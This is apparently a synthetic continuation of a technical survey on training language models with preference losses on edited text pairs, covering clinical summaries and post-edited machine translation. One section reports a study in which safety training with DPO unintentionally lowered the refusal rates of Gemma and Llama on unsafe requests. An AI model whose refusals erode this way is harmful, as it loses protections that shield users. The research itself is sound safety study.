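Mishra and colleagues suggest that edits to a small model's drafts were too simple to help Llama 2. A less charitable reading is that SALT trained Llama 2 to imitate edited drafts that were still mostly the small model's work. Both SALT models scored within 0.4 points of the 34.51 that GPT-2 scored after likelihood training. DPO has no imitation term, which may be why its score fell less with GPT-3.5's edits, though it fell almost as far as SALT's with GPT-4's. A company that trains a new model on edits of an older model's drafts could have the same problem if the new model already writes better than the edited drafts.

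### Edit size and the choice of loss

Mishra and colleagues attribute SALT's uneven results to the size of the edits, since large rewrites break the alignment that SALT relies on. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4's spoiled texts had a ROUGE-1 of 0.86 and a ROUGE-L of 0.84 with the clinicians' texts, while GPT-3.5's had only 0.55 and 0.52. An alignment can match words only in order, so nearly half of the words in GPT-3.5's pairs had no possible match. SALT would penalise the unmatched words in the rejected text whether or not they were wrong.

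Yao and colleagues filtered their imitation edits, which had a similar share of unmatched tokens, but *SYNFAC-EDIT* describes no such filter.

The next table gives SALT's score minus DPO's, so positive numbers favour SALT.

| Pairs | Editor | ROUGE-1 between versions | GPT-2, ROUGE-L | GPT-2, concepts | Llama 2, ROUGE-L | Llama 2, concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted errors | GPT-4 | 0.86 | +1.20 | +1.71 | +0.03 | +0.69 |
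| Inserted errors | GPT-3.5 | 0.55 | −0.36 | −0.79 | +0.17 | +0.55 |
| Repairs | GPT-4 | 0.73 | +2.65 | +0.71 | −0.22 | −0.91 |
| Repairs | GPT-3.5 | 0.55 | +0.21 | +0.39 | −1.61 | −1.67 |

SALT improved relative to DPO in seven of the eight comparisons when GPT-4's closer edits replaced GPT-3.5's. The students' judgements also shifted towards SALT in all three settings they judged. SALT still led for GPT-2 with GPT-3.5's large repairs, and DPO still led for Llama 2 with GPT-4's closer edits, so closeness alone did not determine which loss did better.

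GPT-4's edits differ from GPT-3.5's in quality as well as size, which complicates the comparison. The annotators found that 54% of GPT-4's attempts to insert an error did harm, compared with 33% for GPT-3.5, and that 43% of its repairs helped, compared with 29%. Better edits should improve training with any loss that learns from them.

DPO's results show how much this could matter, because DPO needs no alignment. With inserted errors, switching from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 raised DPO's ROUGE-L by 2.65 points for GPT-2 and 2.32 for Llama 2, while SALT gained 4.21 and 2.18. Better alignment could therefore explain the extra 1.56 points that SALT gained with GPT-2, but SALT had no extra gain with Llama 2. DPO also did better on the closer pairs, though the editor may again be the reason. This result fits poorly with the argument in both SALT papers that DPO is ill-suited to small edits because the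 two versions share so many words.

The estimates of the editors' quality are rough. Annotators' agreement on the errors GPT-4 inserted was 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the disagreement may come from mixed-up labels, because the annotation guidelines in both studies use 0 for a harmful edit in one place and 1 in another. In an example from the 2023 study by Mishra and colleagues, two annotators gave the same label to only one of eight edits. If one of them had reversed the labels, they actually agreed on the other seven.

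Two tests that *SYNFAC-EDIT* does not include could separate edit size from quality and check the alignment explanation. The first would take a single editor's edits, sort the pairs by how close the two versions are, and train on each half separately. The second would use the list of edits that GPT writes before applying them. A program could mark the changed words from a checked version of that list, without alignment. If SALT then did well on large rewrites too, alignment would have been the problem.

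### Newer models

No published study appears to have tested SALT on a model newer than Llama 2. Later clinical studies compare DPO only with likelihood training. In *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025) found that DPO improved Llama 3 and Mistral 2 on complex tasks such as summarisation, while likelihood training was enough for simple classification.

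In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026) returned to the task of writing discharge instructions, using more recent hospital records. They had Llama 3.1 8B repair its own drafts while a separate program pointed out possible errors, then trained it with DPO on the drafts and repairs. Clinicians counted 29 factual errors in the original model's test summaries and 15 after DPO. DPO reduced the number of unsupported statements, but the number of statements that contradicted the source stayed at eight. Likelihood training on clinicians' texts raised the total number of errors to 57.

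These repairs avoid two weaknesses of the ones in *SYNFAC-EDIT*. The drafts come from the model being trained, so it does not learn from a weaker writer, and the error detector identifies what to repair. When the model revised its drafts without a detector, the clinicians counted 31 errors, slightly more than before the revision. But Seethakantha and colleagues used the repaired summaries for DPO and the clinicians' texts for likelihood training. Likelihood training might have done much better on the repaired summaries, so the result is stronger evidence for this way of making pairs than for DPO.

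Newer GPT models may also be better editors. In the study by Jeong and colleagues, nurse practitioners judged all 25 sampled edits by GPT-5.5 reasonable, though GPT-5.5 had a clinician's own summary to work from. Jeong and colleagues did not test SALT, but they caution against assuming, as SALT does, that every clinician's edit is a good example to learn from.

Other methods focus training on the faulty parts of a text without aligning words. *Mask-DPO* (2025) labels each sentence as correct or incorrect, then applies DPO only to the correct sentences of the chosen text and the incorrect sentences of the rejected text, so the two texts need not match at all. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) trains on a short replacement at the point where the model went wrong. It uses a likelihood loss and also gives a DPO version, which would compare the replacement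 with the original words after the same opening and leave out everything that follows. That version would remove the problem of the shared ending, but the paper leaves comparing the two losses to future work.

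## When the preferred text becomes less likely

DPO can reduce its loss while making both versions of an edited text less probable. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen texts as the loss falls during training. Because the probabilities of all texts sum to 1, the probability lost by the chosen and rejected texts goes to other texts, which nobody compared with either version.

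This can happen because the loss depends only on the difference between the two implicit rewards, but that doesn't explain why it does happen. DPO's gradient always includes a term that raises the likelihood of the edited text, so something else must lower it by more.

Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues, who trained the Smaug models with a modified DPO loss in 2024, suspected that the preferred text becomes less likely because it is similar to the rejected text. They measured similarity by edit distance, so lightly edited pairs would be the worst case. Razin and colleagues agree that similarity is the cause, but they mean similarity between the model's internal representations of the two texts.

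### How the rejected word drags down the chosen one

At each position, a language model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden vector. It also stores a list for each token in the vocabulary, and it computes that token's logit by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The DPO loss depends directly only on the logits of the chosen and rejected tokens, but training changes those logits by adjusting parameters that also affect the other tokens.

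Suppose one entry of the hidden vector reflects how negative the answer is, and training changes only this entry. The stored values for "Yes", "No" and "Never" are −2, 2 and 3. To favour "No" over "Never", training has to lower the entry, because "Never" has the larger value. The table shows the effect of lowering it by 1.

| Token | Stored value | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
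|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | −2 | 5% | +2 | 76% |
| No | 2 | 80% | −2 | 22% |
| Never | 3 | 15% | −3 | 2% |

The DPO loss has fallen because "No" is now 14.5 times as probable as "Never", up from 5.3 times. But the model now answers "Yes" three times out of four.

Real hidden vectors have thousands of entries, and training also changes the stored lists, which pushes up the probability of "No". Razin and colleagues prove that, for one-token answers, the chosen token's probability still falls faster when its list has a large dot product with the rejected token's list. It also falls faster when there are probable tokens whose lists point in the direction of the difference between those two lists, as the list for "Yes" does here.

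### Harmless and harmful displacement

They then tested for the effect in a simple setting, where three models had to output one token of agreement or disagreement with a statement. They first trained each model with likelihood on the preferred tokens, then with DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the largest drop in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

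| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | another form of "no", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | other forms of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
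| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | other forms of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

The other forms differ only in a capital letter or a leading space, so the answer means the same and displacement towards them is harmless, or "benign". Displacement towards a much worse answer is "catastrophic", and it occurred when the preferred and rejected tokens meant almost the same.

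The same distinction applies to edits. If a model trained on "Denies chest pain." writes "No chest pain." more often, the change is harmless, but if it writes "Reports chest pain." more often, the note is wrong. Reward accuracy can be equally high in both cases, and the log-probability of the clinician's version can fall equally far, so someone has to read the model's new output to tell them apart.

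With more pairs, the updates also interfere with each other. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a spillover in which training on one pair changes the probability of related answers in other pairs. More careful optimisation would not always prevent displacement. In the three-answer example by Gopalan and colleagues, the best answer has lost probability even at the minimum of the DPO loss.

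### Which pairs are most exposed

For longer texts, Razin and colleagues derived a score that predicts how much a pair will contribute to displacement, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES). Write H(y) for the sum of the hidden vectors at all positions of a text y. The score of an edited text E and an original O is

CHES = H(E)·H(O) − H(E)·H(E).

A higher score means more displacement. To test this, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by score, took a group of 512 from each of five points in the ranking, and trained a model on each group separately. The order of the scores matched the order of the results exactly. The chosen texts gained probability in the low-scoring groups and lost a lot in the high-scoring ones. When they ranked the pairs by edit distance instead, the chosen texts gained probability in almost every group. But UltraFeedback mostly pairs answers by different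 models, so the test is weak evidence about pairs in which one text is a revision of the other.

The formula itself says more about edits. The hidden vectors are the same in both texts up to and including the position of the first changed word. If S is their sum, and A and B are the sums over the remaining positions of the edited text and the original, then

CHES = (S + A)·(B − A).

If the two versions have sums of about the same size, the score can hardly exceed 0 and is closest to 0 when the versions are nearly identical. Light edits should therefore score higher than most pairs of unrelated answers of equal length. The shared opening also affects the score, because its sum, S, multiplies the difference between the endings. The opening contributes nothing to DPO's gradient, but training on the edits after it can still lower its probability.

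The score also tends to be high when the rejected text is the longer one, because over 99% of the dot products between hidden vectors were positive for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback. By this measure, a clinician who cuts the end of a summary creates a riskier pair than one who adds a dose to "Fish oil."

### Safety training that removed refusals

Razin and colleagues also produced a case with serious consequences when they tried to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse more of the unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and a separate judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. If only one answer was a refusal, it became the preferred answer. Otherwise, a reward model chose between them.

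Both models already refused most requests, so both answers were refusals for over 70% of the requests. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on new requests. Learning to prefer one refusal to another made refusals in general less likely. Training only on pairs in which neither answer was a refusal had the same effect.

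Edited pairs resemble these pairs of refusals because the two versions usually say much the same thing. The damage is easier to overlook in a medical note because no judge model sorts the output into two clear classes.

Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected scores prevented the drop and raised the refusal rates more than keeping all the pairs and adding a likelihood loss did. The method still worked with up to 15% of the pairs, but the refusal rates fell again when more were kept. Someone with a thousand edits could thus be left with 50 to 150, and the filter would tend to discard the lightest corrections.

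### Adding a likelihood term

The most common remedy is to reward the model for making the edited text probable in its own right. In the formulas below, Δ(y) = log p(y) − log p_ref(y) is the change in the log-probability of text y since preference training began.

| Method | Loss |
|---|---|
| SLiC-HF | max(0, δ − log p(E) + log p(O)) − λ log p(T) |
| Contrastive preference optimisation (CPO) | −log σ(β log p(E) − β log p(O)) − log p(E) |
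| Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) | −log P(E) − λ log σ(log odds(E) − log odds(O)) |
| DPO plus likelihood | −log σ(βΔ(E) − βΔ(O)) − α log p(E) |
| DPO-Positive | −log σ(βΔ(E) − βΔ(O) − βλ max(0, −Δ(E))) |

*SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) uses a loss with two terms. The first pushes the two texts apart until the chosen one is e^δ times as probable as the rejected one. The second raises the likelihood of a target text, which may be a human-written summary or the model's own best attempt. With edits, the edited text would be the obvious target. The method needs no reference model, and its first term reaches zero only when the model ranks the pair correctly, whereas a low DPO loss does not guarantee a correct ranking.

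Zhao and colleagues tested SLiC-HF on summaries of Reddit posts with a T5 model of 770 million parameters. A separate ranking model preferred the original model's summaries to human ones in 45.0% of cases. This rose to 51.7% after likelihood training on the preferred summaries and to 82.9% with SLiC-HF on the preference pairs. But the average summary grew from 24 words to 41, and kept growing with further training. They also used the same ranking model to decide when to stop training, which makes the result look better than it is.

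CPO, originally a method for machine translation, also drops the reference model and adds the full likelihood loss on the chosen text. ORPO does the same with odds in place of probabilities, where odds(y) = P(y)/(1 − P(y)) and P(y) is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Both methods save the memory of a second copy of the model, but they lack DPO's measure of how far the model has moved from the reference model.

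In 2024, Richard Pang and colleagues added a likelihood loss to DPO and kept the reference model. How much this protects the preferred text depends on the loss's weight, α, and on the length of the text. In the edit from "one" to "two", a likelihood loss with α = 1 pushes up the logit of "two" 18 times as strongly as DPO does at first (0.9 against 0.05). Training is then mostly imitation, with a slight preference term, which brings back imitation's problems. Many training programs average the likelihood loss over the tokens, which reduces the push to 0.18 in a five-word summary and 0.0045 in a 200-token note.

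DPO-Positive, the loss behind the Smaug models, adds a penalty to DPO only when the chosen text becomes less probable than it was under the reference model. Suppose the log-probability of the edited text has fallen by 2 and that of the original by 4. The DPO margin is 2β, so the loss is lower than before training. DPO-Positive with λ = 5 subtracts a further 10β, which leaves a margin of −8β and a loss higher than before training. Displacement is still possible, because the loss would be lower than before training if the original's log-probability had fallen by more than 12.

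DPO-Positive also uses only the total likelihood of the whole text, so the model can raise the probability of easy words while lowering that of the one word the editor added. Fodeh and colleagues call this "preferred-token erosion" and guard against it with a likelihood term on improbable chosen tokens. On scientific abstracts, their method improved the scores for labels and links by 11.6% relative to likelihood training alone.

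### Weakening the push on the rejected text

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, leave the chosen text alone and multiply the rejected text's reward by a factor f between 0 and 1:

L = −log σ(βΔ(E) − fβΔ(O)).

They compare one training step with this loss to one step of ordinary DPO. The chosen text ends up more likely with this loss if the gradients of log p(E) and log p(O) point in similar directions, so that lowering the likelihood of one text would also lower that of the other. This condition held for 71.4% of UltraFeedback test pairs with Llama 3 8B. However, the loss also produces a smaller margin between the rewards. In an edited pair, the shared opening no longer cancels. It keeps a weight of 1 − f on the chosen side, so the loss slightly reinforces it.

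A small change prevented most of the displacement. With f = 0.95, the trained Llama model had a perplexity of 4.5 on the test set's chosen answers, compared with 19.0 after DPO. These perplexities correspond to typical token probabilities of about 22% and 5%.

The models' answers hardly improved, however. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4o grades answers out of 10, Llama scored 6.44 with f = 0.95 and 6.51 with DPO, while Qwen 2 7B scored 6.88 with both. With f = 0.9, Llama rose to 6.74 but Qwen fell to 6.73. Yang and colleagues also report higher win rates than DPO, but they asked the judge to consider how close each answer was to the reference answer, which favours a method designed to keep such answers probable. Quadrupling the typical token probability of the chosen answers left the grades almost unchanged, so most of the displacement on these data was probably harmless.

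### The remedies compared on chat data

A comparison by Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, supports the same conclusion. They trained Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback and had GPT-4.1 compare its answers to 805 questions with GPT-4 Turbo's. The first column of results adjusts for GPT-4.1's bias towards long answers.

| Training | Win rate, adjusted for length | Win rate |
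|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 3.7% | 10.2% |
| DPO | 9.4% | 16.8% |
| DPO plus likelihood | 4.3% | 8.5% |
| DPO-Positive | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| DPO on the 90% of pairs kept by CHES | 8.1% | 13.9% |
| DPO on the 50% of pairs kept by CHES | 6.2% | 11.9% |
| MixDPO | 14.4% | 36.7% |

Every established remedy did worse than plain DPO. Computing the filtering scores for 60,000 pairs also took 50 minutes on eight H100 processors, longer than the training itself. The paper doesn't describe how carefully the older methods were tuned, and a different α or λ might have helped them.

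Pang and colleagues' own method, MixDPO, sorts the pairs by the difference between their quality ratings. It applies DPO to the pairs with a clear difference, then uses likelihood training on the chosen text from the rest. The result depends heavily on the cut-off. With about 10% of the pairs in the likelihood stage, the adjusted win rate was 14.4%, but with about half of them it fell to 3.8%, no better than before preference training. On another benchmark, Arena-Hard, MixDPO scored below DPO (16.6% against 20.4%).

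A light edit can express a clear preference, so this rule should not be applied to edits by treating every light one as doubtful. Correcting a dose may change only one digit, but it leaves no doubt about which version is better. In UltraFeedback, too, pairs with close ratings tended to differ slightly more in meaning than other pairs, as measured by a model.

### Weighting the words that differ

A more targeted remedy lowers the penalty on rejected tokens that did nothing wrong. On ordinary preference pairs the benefit depends on how a method finds them. *GAW-PO* compares four such methods on Olmo 3 7B, with these average scores over its 11 benchmarks:

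| Method | How it weights a token | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | equally | 41.0 |
| AAO | less if the other answer contains a similar token anywhere | 40.5 |
| TI-DPO | by how strongly the output depends on it | 40.9 |
| TIS-DPO | by the difference between two contrasting models' probabilities | 41.3 |
| GAW-PO | less if penalising it would hinder learning the chosen answer | 42.0 |

Two of the four did slightly worse than DPO. Computing the weights for the best one took 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for a training run, although the weights can be reused.

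*Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* uses a rule that takes less computation, ignoring every token whose frequency in the training texts exceeds a threshold. This could be dangerous for medical notes, where "no" and "denies" are common and are often the words that make the correction.

*TokenRatio* (2026) objects that methods such as TIS-DPO still learn from a single judgement of the whole text and only distribute it differently across its tokens. This objection is weaker for edits, because the editor has shown which words to change.

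Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *TD-DPO*, use this information. They wanted to stop models that talk with autistic children from agreeing with a child's wrong answer or following a change of subject. GPT-4.1 made minimal edits to a model's replies, either correcting a bad reply or spoiling a good one, and an expert removed unsuitable pairs, leaving 912 for training and 182 for testing. The replies were only about 13 to 17 Chinese characters long, so even a minimal edit changed much of the text.

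Their loss, TD-DPO, gives a rejected token double weight if it belongs to a changed passage and half weight if it belongs to a shared one. Tokens in the chosen text keep their normal weight. The first three columns below show how often GPT-4.1 judged the replies free of the two faults. The last two show the length of Qwen's replies and its average loss per token on real therapists' replies, where lower is better.

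| Training | Llama 3 Chinese 8B | Yi 1.5 9B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Tokens per reply | Loss on therapists' replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edited pairs | 61.0% | 63.7% | 58.2% | 9.5 | 2.25 |
| Likelihood on chosen replies | 67.0% | 73.6% | 68.1% | – | – |
| ORPO | 65.4% | 65.9% | 70.3% | 9.5 | 2.27 |
| CPO | 86.8% | 81.3% | 80.8% | 8.8 | 2.32 |
| DPO | 78.6% | 79.7% | 86.8% | 17.8 | 2.71 |
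| TD-DPO | 88.5% | 89.0% | 92.3% | 7.8 | 2.51 |

All the methods that contrast the two versions, except ORPO, clearly beat imitation of the chosen replies. TD-DPO did best on all three models, and a human expert's ratings were consistent with this. It beat CPO by only three test replies on Llama, but by 14 and 21 on the other two models.

DPO nearly doubled the length of Qwen's replies and raised the share of repeated four-token sequences from 1% to about 4%. Lai and colleagues traced this to the token that ends a reply, which had become much less probable where replies should end. Both versions of a reply end with this token, but after different words. DPO raises the token's probability in the preferred version and lowers it in the other, and these effects need not cancel. TD-DPO kept the token's probability close to its earlier level. However, the therapists' replies were less probable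 under TD-DPO than under CPO or ORPO, so TD-DPO protects the model's earlier skills less well than a likelihood term does.

TD-DPO may succeed partly because its weights add an implicit likelihood term. A shared opening counts fully in the chosen reply and half in the rejected one, so the loss reinforces it at half strength. Lai and colleagues also tried applying the same weights to both replies, which restores the cancellation. The success rate on Qwen fell from 92.3% to 90.1%, and the share of repeats rose from 0.3% to 1.4%. When they applied the weights to the chosen reply alone, which makes the loss penalise the opening, the success rate was 80.8% and the share of repeats 5.3%. They attribute this ordering to the benefit of keeping the chosen reply's updates mild, but one would also expect it if reinforcing the shared words matters.

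Yao and colleagues suggest that DPO should count only the words removed from the original, which would set the weight of shared words in the rejected text to zero. In Lai and colleagues' tests, a weight of 0.5 worked best, and performance declined as the weight approached zero.

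## Translators' corrections of machine translation

Companies that publish in many languages often machine-translate a text first and pay professional translators to correct the result, a practice called post-editing. They publish the edited version and usually discard the machine's. If they later train a model on the edited version, they treat it as an ordinary reference translation. Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024), in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, argue that this wastes information, because the discarded translation and its correction form a preference pair.

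### Preferences by construction

Developers usually collect preference data by showing an annotator two finished texts and asking which is better. This can be hard to answer for translations, since one may be more fluent and the other more faithful. Berger and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which people agreed with one another less when they ranked pairs of translations than when they rated translations on a five-point scale.

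A post-editor starts with one translation, decides what is wrong with it and writes a better one. The preference comes before the second translation, so Berger and colleagues call it reliable by construction.

The argument shows that the editor meant to improve the draft, but not that the edit did improve it. The GPT models' edits in *SYNFAC-EDIT* were also meant to improve drafts, and annotators usually preferred the drafts. Professional translators should do better, but Berger and colleagues did not have anyone check the pairs.

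### Weights on single words

The same group had first tried a method closer to SALT. In *Enhancing Supervised Learning with Contrastive Markings in Neural Machine Translation Training*, Berger, Exel and colleagues (2023) had a model translate each training sentence and compared its translation with the translator's edited version. They found the longest series of tokens that occurs in the same order in both. The model's tokens in this series got a weight of +0.5 on their log-probability, and its other tokens got −0.5. The loss also included ordinary likelihood on the edited text.

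A negative weight on log p gives reversed likelihood, not the unlikelihood loss. When the researchers marked a fixed set of translations once, results improved at first and then got worse, so they had the model translate the training sentences again after every pass through the data. This probably helped because once the model stops writing a word, the word no longer appears in the new translations and training stops lowering its probability.

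On 7,000 English-German examples, the markings reduced the translation edit rate (TER) from 31.3 to 30.7. TER is the number of edits per 100 words needed to turn the model's output into the translator's version. In a second experiment, the model first learned to imitate the old system whose output the translators had corrected, and the markings then reduced TER from 30.8 to 30.4. The markings helped slightly less in this experiment (0.4 points against 0.6), and the rest of the improvement came from imitating the old system. Berger and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a model learns more from feedback on output like its own. As with SALT, some of the gain from the markings may come from rewarding the correct words.

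### Aiming for a fixed gap

The group's 2024 study used a relative of DPO called identity preference optimisation (IPO) to compare whole texts. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues developed IPO in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) to deal with preferences that always go the same way. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a text that wins every comparison must have an infinitely higher reward than the loser. The best model for such rewards gives the losing text a probability of zero, whatever the value of β, so the penalty for departing from the reference model no longer restrains training. Edits create this problem because the data contain only one comparison for each correction, and the correction wins it even if only 80% of translators would prefer it.

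IPO replaces the reward with the probability that a text beats a randomly chosen alternative. This probability cannot exceed 1, so the penalty always keeps some force. Write h = Δ(E) − Δ(O) for the change in the log-odds of the edited text against the original since preference training began. The loss trains h towards 1/β if the first text of a pair won and towards 0 if it lost. Each pair counts in both orders, and swapping the texts turns h into −h, so the two squared errors add up to

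(h − 1/β)² + (−h)² = 2(h − 1/(2β))² + a constant.

Leaving out the factor and the constant gives the IPO loss:

L = (h − 1/(2β))².

This loss is smallest at h = 1/(2β) and rises on both sides. At β = 0.1 the minimum is at h = 5, so training stops increasing h once the odds of the edited text have grown by a factor of about 148. At the same point, DPO with the same β still gives the pair about three-quarters of its initial weight and continues to increase h.

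Chen and colleagues prove that a model trained towards IPO's fixed gap can still rank the rejected text above the preferred one, even when the loss is zero. This happens when the reference model gives the rejected text a log-probability more than 1/(2β) higher than that of the preferred text.

Berger and colleagues also tested adding a likelihood loss on the edited text, −log p(E), to IPO. They call this combination dCPO because it resembles CPO but uses IPO's fixed gap and keeps the reference model.

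The training objective averaged log-probabilities over the tokens of each text, which made a target of 5 very large. The average gap between the two versions grew by less than 0.3 in every model. The squared error therefore gave every pair an almost constant weight, much like the unweighted baseline whose output degenerated in the DPO paper. A low learning rate and early stopping probably did more than the fixed target to prevent the same collapse here.

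Averaging also keeps the shared opening from cancelling exactly. If an edit lengthens a translation from 10 tokens to 12, each opening token counts for 1/12 in the edited version and 1/10 in the original. The contrast then slightly lowers the probability of words that the translator accepted.

### Five ways to train on the corrections

The experiment used Tower-Base, an open multilingual language model from 2024, and corrections from two public competitions. The 7,000 English-German examples came from Wikipedia and the 9,290 English-Russian ones from Microsoft Office material. Each example contains a source text, a translation by an older system and the translator's corrected version. Translators had left 6.4% of the German training examples unchanged and 56.7% of the Russian ones. On the test sets, the machine and edited translations differed by about 36 edits per 100 words in German and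 17 in Russian, far more than in the clinicians' notes.

Berger and colleagues trained the model with likelihood, IPO or dCPO alone, and with likelihood followed by either IPO or dCPO. They scored the translations with XCOMET-XXL, a neural network trained to judge translation quality. The version used for this table compares each translation only with its source, and higher scores are better.

| Translation | German | Russian |
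|---|---|---|
| Original machine translation | 94.47 | 91.35 |
| Translators' edited version | 97.01 | 93.78 |
| Tower-Base before training | 94.75 | 65.07 |
| Likelihood | 97.01 | 93.55 |
| IPO | 97.18 | 72.90 |
| dCPO | 97.51 | 93.73 |
| Likelihood, then IPO | 97.48 | 94.40 |
| Likelihood, then dCPO | 97.57 | 94.76 |

IPO alone worked for translation into German, which Tower-Base could already do. In the Russian tests, the untrained model often translated its instructions instead of the source text. IPO mainly changes which of two texts is more probable, so if both are very improbable, the model may still produce neither. Likelihood training taught the model the task, as did the likelihood term in dCPO.

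Likelihood followed by dCPO scored highest in both languages. For Russian, its lead over every other method was statistically significant. For German, its lead was significant over likelihood alone, but not over dCPO alone or likelihood followed by IPO.

The comparison between likelihood alone and likelihood followed by IPO is more informative about the role of the original translations. The IPO stage contains no likelihood loss, so extra imitation cannot explain its gains of 0.47 points in German and 0.85 in Russian. The SALT experiments on clinicians' edits lacked this control.

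Several models also scored higher than the human translators, which is a reason to be careful with the metric. Berger and colleagues used a smaller version of XCOMET to decide when to stop training, which may favour their models on the larger version. Likelihood followed by dCPO also scored better than likelihood alone in both languages on MetricX, a separate neural metric. But word-overlap scores fell in early experiments with preference training, and the study has no systematic human evaluation. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Rei and colleagues (2024), in *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?*, also report that neural and word-based metrics can give conflicting results for preference-trained translation.

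### Imitation also raised the uncorrected text

Berger and colleagues then measured the probability each model assigned to the two versions of the edited test pairs. In the next table, the gap is the average log-probability per token of the edited text minus that of the original. The share is the ranking accuracy, here adjusted for length, with its 95% confidence interval.

| Training | German gap | German share | Russian gap | Russian share |
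|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.049 | 57.8% (54.6–61.0) | 0.161 | 59.5% (54.7–64.3) |
| Likelihood | 0.073 | 61.7% (58.5–64.8) | 0.133 | 57.2% (52.3–62.1) |
| IPO | 0.134 | 68.3% (65.3–71.3) | 0.217 | 62.3% (57.5–67.1) |
| dCPO | 0.124 | 67.6% (64.6–70.6) | 0.240 | 62.3% (57.5–67.1) |
| Likelihood, then IPO | 0.157 | 69.9% (66.9–72.8) | 0.263 | 63.0% (58.3–67.8) |
| Likelihood, then dCPO | 0.150 | 69.3% (66.4–72.3) | 0.419 | 68.4% (63.8–72.9) |

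Likelihood training made both versions more probable in both languages, although it never used the original translations. In Russian, the originals gained more than the corrections, so the gap narrowed from 0.161 to 0.133. This means a typical token in the corrected translation went from being 17% more probable than one in the original to 14%. After likelihood training and dCPO, it was 52% more probable.

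The Russian shares are less certain because they rest on only 395 pairs. The model preferred the correction in 235 of them before training, 226 after likelihood training and 270 after the combined sequence. The intervals for the first two overlap almost entirely, so the drop of nine pairs may be due to chance. The interval for the combined sequence starts at 63.8%, just above the upper end of the interval for likelihood training alone (62.1%), but it overlaps slightly with the interval for the untrained model. Because all the models ranked the same pairs, a pair-by-pair test would be more precise.

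Berger and colleagues suggest that the originals became more probable because the model represents the two versions in similar ways, so an update that raises the probability of one also raises that of the other. A simpler explanation for Russian may be that more than half of the "edited" training texts are identical to the output of Microsoft's system, so imitating them teaches the model to write like that system. These pairs add nothing to the contrast in IPO, because the gap between two identical texts is always zero. The researchers could have tested this explanation by training only on the Russian pairs that translators had changed, but they did not.

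The likelihood loss has no term for the text that the editor rejected. It can fall as the model learns the subject, vocabulary and general style that the original and edited translations share, so a low loss on edited text does not show that the model has learned the corrections. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that training on preferred texts alone hardly improves ranking accuracy.

Making the original translation more probable is not always a problem, since most of its words are right. Likelihood training raised the Russian quality score by 28 points even as the gap narrowed. The harm comes from making the words that the translator changed more probable, and an average over whole texts can hide this.

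### Corrections of single terms

In *Learning to Translate Ambiguous Terminology by Preference Optimization on Post-Edits*, Berger, Eschbach-Dymanus and colleagues (2025) collected 123,518 English-German examples in which a translator had replaced one valid dictionary term with another. The dictionary has 27 German translations for "transfer", for instance, and a transfer of goods needs a different word from a transfer of data.

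Likelihood training on the corrections raised the share of correct terms from 36.1% to 53.7% for the 7-billion-parameter Tower-Base. But the trained model still repeated the exact mistake in the original translation in 34.4% of cases. GPT-4.1, without training on the corrections, chose the right term in 43.5% of cases, and its accuracy fell to 37.1% when the prompt listed the possible translations.

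The researchers then continued training with several losses. To contrast the two versions, they used IPO without the reference model and limited the effect of its squared error, which had overwhelmed the likelihood term. Extra likelihood training on the terms and the full text brought accuracy to 55.8%, compared with a baseline of 53.7%. Adding contrasts on both, with more weight on likelihood, brought it to 56.3%. Only the second result was significantly better than the baseline, but it was just half a point above the first, so most of the gain may come from concentrating on the terms rather than contrasting the versions. Training on the terms alone reduced general translation quality, so the full-text likelihood loss was still needed.

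Translators can also mark errors without correcting them. Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, trained a 602-million-parameter translation model on such markings. Their loss applies ordinary likelihood to the words before the first error and leaves out correct words after it. For each marked error, it uses −log(1 − P), where P is the probability of the whole marked phrase.

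This form of unlikelihood avoids some misplaced penalties. Suppose the model wrongly chooses the word "disguise", giving the token "dis" a probability of 0.3 and "guise" 0.99. Ordinary unlikelihood would push their logits down by 0.3 and 0.99, although "guise" is the right way to continue "dis". The new loss pushes each logit down by (1 − p) × P/(1 − P), where p is the token's probability and P is the whole phrase's, here 0.297. This gives 0.30 for "dis" and 0.004 for "guise". However, a long phrase usually has a tiny P, so the penalty on it is weak.

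The researchers added the parts of the method one at a time and measured the results with MetricX, where lower is better:

| Training | English-German | Chinese-English |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood on all words | 3.573 | 4.253 |
| Likelihood on correct words only | 3.488 | 4.120 |
| Plus the penalty on errors | 3.325 | 4.088 |
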